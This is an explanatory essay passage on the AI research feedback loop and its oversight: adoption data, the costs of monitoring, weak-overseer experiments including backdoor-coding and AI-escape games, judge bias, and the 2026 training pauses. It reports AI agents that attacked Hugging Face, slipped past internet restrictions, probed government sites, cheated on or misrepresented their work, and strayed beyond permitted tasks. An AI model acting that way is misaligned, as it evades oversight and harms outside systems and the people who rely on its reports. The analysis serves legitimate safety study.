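Rapid progress would weaken oversight even if each new model were no more likely to misbehave than the last. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. In the calculation with r at about 1.4, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. A company's software might be twice as good by the time testers had finished and the company had read the results.

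*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 is compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology would develop ten times as fast, but people would still need just as much time to think, argue and hold elections.

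A misaligned AI that helped to train its successor might also pass on its aims, and people who no longer did the research would be less able to notice. Such AIs may only need people to keep approving each new model before understanding the previous one, whereas the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need a place where nobody can switch them off.

A company can break this loop by pausing between generations, because it decides whether a new model gets to do research. But competition discourages pausing. At today's pace, a company that paused for three months would fall three months behind its rivals. If its rivals had become ten times as fast, the same pause would put it behind by as much progress as they now make in two and a half years.

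### Measurements that would settle the question

Much of the disagreement about the loop comes from missing data, and the companies have most of it. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need, and the table gives the most important items.

| What is unknown | How to find out |
|---|---|
| How fast software is improving | Publish the computing power used to train models since 2024 |
| How fast research effort is growing | Publish separate spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research |
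| Whether a shortage of chips limits research | Give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and compare their progress |
| How much a better model adds | Run a randomised trial of research with more and less capable models |
| How much AI can do alone | Record the share of technical advances that AI produces, and test it on real training problems |

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much is spent on running AI researchers. Randomised experiments with whole teams would be expensive, but a company could use AI agents in place of the human researchers. It could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

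These measurements would have to continue, since the loop could cross the threshold within months. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures to officials and independent auditors. Anthropic's cooperation with METR shows that a company can give outsiders much of this information without publishing it, though other researchers then can't check the conclusions.

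## Do slow adoption and AI-assisted oversight offset the risk?

Hospitals and banks may take years to use the results of AI research, even if that research speeds up inside a few companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to develop controls. Another common reply is that overseers can use AI too, so they gain speed and numbers along with the systems they oversee.

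There is good evidence for part of both arguments, the one from slow adoption and the one from AI-assisted oversight. American firms are adopting AI gradually, but developers run their strongest models internally before anyone else can adopt them. AI monitors can check far more work than people can read, but researchers estimate that they would often fail against a much more capable model. AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them.

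### Why adoption takes so long

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides AI progress into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, and other organisations decide whether to use them. Over a longer period, those organisations adapt their working habits and rules. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

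Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it. Errors like this are hard to find in complex models, and regulators often require long testing before they allow such products.

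Real-world experience also accumulates slowly. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the existing ones drove well enough.

Even useful and safe inventions may require people to reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

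### What the adoption figures show

According to the US Census Bureau, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, an increase of half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. New technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, so this projection is rough, but the figures fit gradual adoption much better than a sudden change across the economy.

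Adoption figures also don't measure how much each firm uses AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. These figures are old for this field, but people can still have access to a powerful tool without using it for anything important.

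However, the Census figure counts a corner shop and a large bank equally, and one AI company with 30,000 agents hardly changes it. A small share of users can still matter a great deal. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused widespread disruption even though it affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers.

Developers also adopt AI before the rest of the economy does. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use research-automating AI systems internally, and that a great deal of research could become automated without outsiders knowing. This is a problem for the main claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so the model harmed Hugging Face even though Hugging Face hadn't adopted it.

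Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running thousands of agents with a route to the internet is a form of deployment, and that ordinary security measures would have prevented the attack. That seems largely right, but their answer depends on OpenAI's controls, and slow adoption elsewhere gave OpenAI no extra time to improve them.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that someone who wants to cause harm can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They use the speed of adoption to predict effects on jobs and productivity, but for deliberate misuse they rely on a separate argument about whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

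They have also accepted some evidence of rapid progress. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code or the agents' records. They still count the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

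They concede in their 2025 guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They don't expect this to remove the limits on adoption, since a model that improves its own design still can't shorten a clinical trial. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled doesn't refute them, because it concerns the invention stage. But faster invention means organisations have to assess new models more often while still adapting to old ones.

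### Can people keep control without matching AI's speed?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people rarely need to react at machine speed to stay in control. In the few jobs that require that speed, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a limited tool, and people control the system as a whole.

They reject two extreme arrangements. In one, people leave all safety decisions to the AI. In the other, a person approves every action, which takes away most of the benefit of automation. That person either begins to approve everything or works for a company that loses business to a less careful competitor. Between these extremes, companies can:

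- audit a system before use and at intervals afterwards
- monitor it and call a person when its behaviour looks unusual
- give it access only to the data and tools it needs
- make its actions reversible
- build it to return to a safe state after a fault.

Stock market circuit breakers already work without anyone reacting at machine speed. The guide makes the stronger claim that controlling AI is "not particularly hard", even without alignment (giving AI the aims its developers intend). In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disagrees and calls technical progress on alignment urgent.

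The incidents of 2026 suggest that many useful controls already exist, but that companies don't reliably apply them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company may have the staff and tools to supervise its agents properly but not use them, because supervision takes time and money. Automating research could narrow the gap if AI does more of the checking, or widen it if people lose the expertise to judge the work.

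Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives to help, because unreliable AI loses money. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly had the most cautious approach, became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, partly because of its safety problems. This is good evidence that safety and commercial success can go together, but it comes from an industry where accidents happen on public streets and regulators can take away a licence. Outsiders can much more easily miss a fault in a company's internal research agents.

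### What AI monitoring costs

An AI monitor reads the records of other AI systems and looks for signs of trouble. Usually, the company records what its agents do, a program that uses little compute checks all the records, and a more capable model examines those that look suspicious. People then decide what to do about the remaining cases.

The computing cost of the two automatic checks is:

extra cost = cost of cheap check + (share flagged × cost of thorough check)

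Suppose that checking every action thoroughly would add 23% to the cost of running the agents. If a cheaper check screens every action first, adding 0.5%, and only the 2% it flags get the thorough check, the total added cost is 0.5% + (0.02 × 23%), or just under 1%. Anthropic achieved a similar saving with its two-stage check for forbidden content.

Human reviewers may cost more than computers. If 30,000 agents each take one action a minute, they take 43.2 million actions a day, and the cheap check flags 864,000 of them. The table shows how many people the company would need if each remaining case took five minutes to review.

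| Arrangement | Cases for people each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People review every action | 43.2 million | 450,000 |
| Thorough check dismisses 95% of flagged actions | 43,200 | 450 |
| Thorough check dismisses 99% of flagged actions | 8,640 | 90 |

Automation makes the review possible, but a small difference in the rate of false alarms changes the number of reviewers needed fivefold. The automatic checks also miss some harmful actions. If each check catches 90% of the harmful actions it examines, the two together pass only 81% of them on to a person. A company could catch more by flagging more actions, but it would need more reviewers.

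Srikumar and Nguyen write that a bank that recorded every step its agents took would also have to store and process an enormous amount of data, some of it held by other companies. Monitoring matters more when agents act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, than when they only look things up. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act directly rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend watching high-risk agents closely and recording less about an agent that summarises meetings.

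*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a useful test of whether such a system can grow. Checking each change has to take less effort as the number of changes rises, or people will skip checks when they are busy. Software should therefore do every check it can, while people focus on the much smaller number of decisions about what a program should do.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) presents the problem as a law of control systems, in which the variety of an overseer's possible responses must at least equal the variety of behaviour that needs correcting:

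H(O) ≥ H(A)

H(A) measures the variety in the agents' behaviour, and H(O) measures the variety that the overseers can handle. Adding agents and tools increases H(A) very quickly, while a person's abilities stay the same, so people can't keep up unaided. Control may still be possible, because AI tools can raise H(O) and limits on the agents can lower H(A). An agent that can only read one database, for example, has few ways to do harm. *The CASE Framework* recommends making each team responsible for its own agents and refusing to deploy agents where the condition isn't met. To apply this rule, a company would have to measure both quantities, which is difficult.

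### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

A company may want to use an older model as its monitor because it trusts that model more. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well this might work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into a chance of winning:

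overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower has a chance of 1/11, or about 9%.

A model's skill at a game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how models' ratings in each game rose with their general ratings. They took the general ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

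| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one hidden opponent through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, overseers do best in Debate, where they succeed little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They usually fail in the other games.

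The percentages are already based on the best use of "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A smaller gap between models makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of five checks has a 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general capability than their opponents did, so improving the overseer helps. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, though the faults were no better hidden.

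These results give reason to worry about large gaps in ability, but they don't measure failure rates in real companies. Engels and colleagues used older models that they had instructed to deceive, and the escape in Wargames was role-play. Nobody observed the nested process, and the overseers had no people helping them. A gap of 400 points is also large, since on the same scale people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. If AIs of about the same ability can monitor human-level AIs, the gap may be small or zero. But a company that used only an older, trusted model for monitoring would face a growing gap as its newest models improved.

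Repeated success is harder than a single success. If each new generation of AI has a chance p of permanently escaping control, and a generation lasts for a time τ, then:

chance of keeping control until time t = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a 1% chance of failure per generation, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 69 generations. That takes 23 years if a new generation arrives every four months, but less than six years if one arrives every month. Faster progress therefore raises the risk per year even if each generation is no more dangerous. The 1% is illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of failure per generation.

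### AI judges favour similar models

Using a monitor of equal ability closes the gap but creates a different problem, because models of similar ability often make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how such similarity affects AI judges. They started from an existing measure of whether two models are right and wrong on the same questions:

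similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues improved the measure by distinguishing between different wrong answers and accounting for how likely a model is to give each one.

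Nine models then judged 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself. One version of Alibaba's Qwen judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a version of Meta's Llama to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

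Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The link remained after they allowed for accuracy, so it can't be explained just by good judges and accurate models both often being right. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was weakest for some of the most capable judges. A company therefore can't avoid biased checking just by stopping models from marking their own work.

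The same study found that when a weaker model labelled examples to train a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two differed. A company might therefore choose a monitor that makes different mistakes from the model it checks over one with a slightly higher test score. Such a monitor becomes harder to find as models improve, because more capable models make more similar mistakes, as both Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found.

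### Automated safety research

AI could also help people find better oversight methods. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. Chan and colleagues cite another case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. If a company can run thousands of such researchers, AI could help safety work as much as it helps the work of making models more capable.

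The Anthropic study is encouraging for known faults. But mitigating a fault can mean only making it less common, which may not be enough if a single failure can do severe harm. The researchers were also working towards chosen targets, so the result shows much less about faults that nobody has noticed. Anthropic was studying its own technology, so independent replication would be valuable.

People also have to check what the automated researchers produce. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. A proposed safety method that only appears to work could be worse than no new method, because a company might rely on it to give agents more freedom. METR's investigators had similar difficulty, on a small scale, checking the work of the AI copies that read transcripts for them.

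### When can defence keep pace?

AI helps defenders most when they can do all their work on a computer. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace in cybersecurity but are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person at a time.

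Even in cyber defence, AI that speeds up both attackers and defenders can leave organisations more exposed, because people still take time to test and install repairs. Suppose that after a software flaw becomes known, attackers need 10 days to exploit it and the developer needs 5 days to write a repair. A hospital then takes 30 days to test and install the repair, so it is exposed from day 10 to day 35, a total of 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' and the developer's work to an hour each, the hospital still takes 30 days and is exposed for all of them.

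Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about cybersecurity because defenders have adapted before. For years, freely available software has been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders often gained more from it than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful. When malicious programs first spread widely over the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites.

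Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks wherever they come from. Governments would help schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to find their own weaknesses. To protect against biological attacks, they could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. This seems better suited to human-level AI than relying only on controlling the most advanced models, because many developers may soon have such models. But the work is slow, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has done little of it so far.

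### Slowing AI down on purpose

If oversight can't keep up with AI, companies can slow the AI down. Running half as many agents roughly halves the mistakes they can make before anyone notices, but also gives up about half of their work. Removing a permission can sacrifice much less work. An agent that edits documents doesn't need to create administrator accounts, though one that repairs servers might.

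A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group that includes people who defend important systems. These defenders can then find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities. But their head start is temporary. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. Staged release also keeps useful tools from law-abiding customers, and by itself it doesn't limit what a developer does with the model internally.

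Governments could slow development more directly. Chan and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much AI abilities may increase within a given period, or requiring companies to take certain safety measures before they expand automated research. They warn that such rules would delay benefits, including medical treatments, and that a government could misuse them to hold back every company except a favourite. Competing companies would also need a way to check that the others were obeying.

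### The pauses of 2026

After the summer's hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most advanced work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
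| Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning, and external hacking tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September, until it is confident in additional safeguards |

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop large parts of its work when its leaders decide to, even without a law requiring it and despite strong competition. But both companies acted only after agents had caused trouble, and they continued many of their other activities. The pauses don't show that a company would recognise every danger in time, or that it could stop agents that had copied themselves to other people's computers.

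Stopping also didn't solve the underlying problem. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced the broader pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. By either account, weeks of extra work on safeguards were not enough.

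We don't know exactly how much progress the pauses sacrificed, but we can estimate an upper limit for the two-week one. If better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, two weeks of progress raise efficiency by about 7%. OpenAI gave up less than that, because much of its research continued. Delaying a new product can be a bigger setback. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks.
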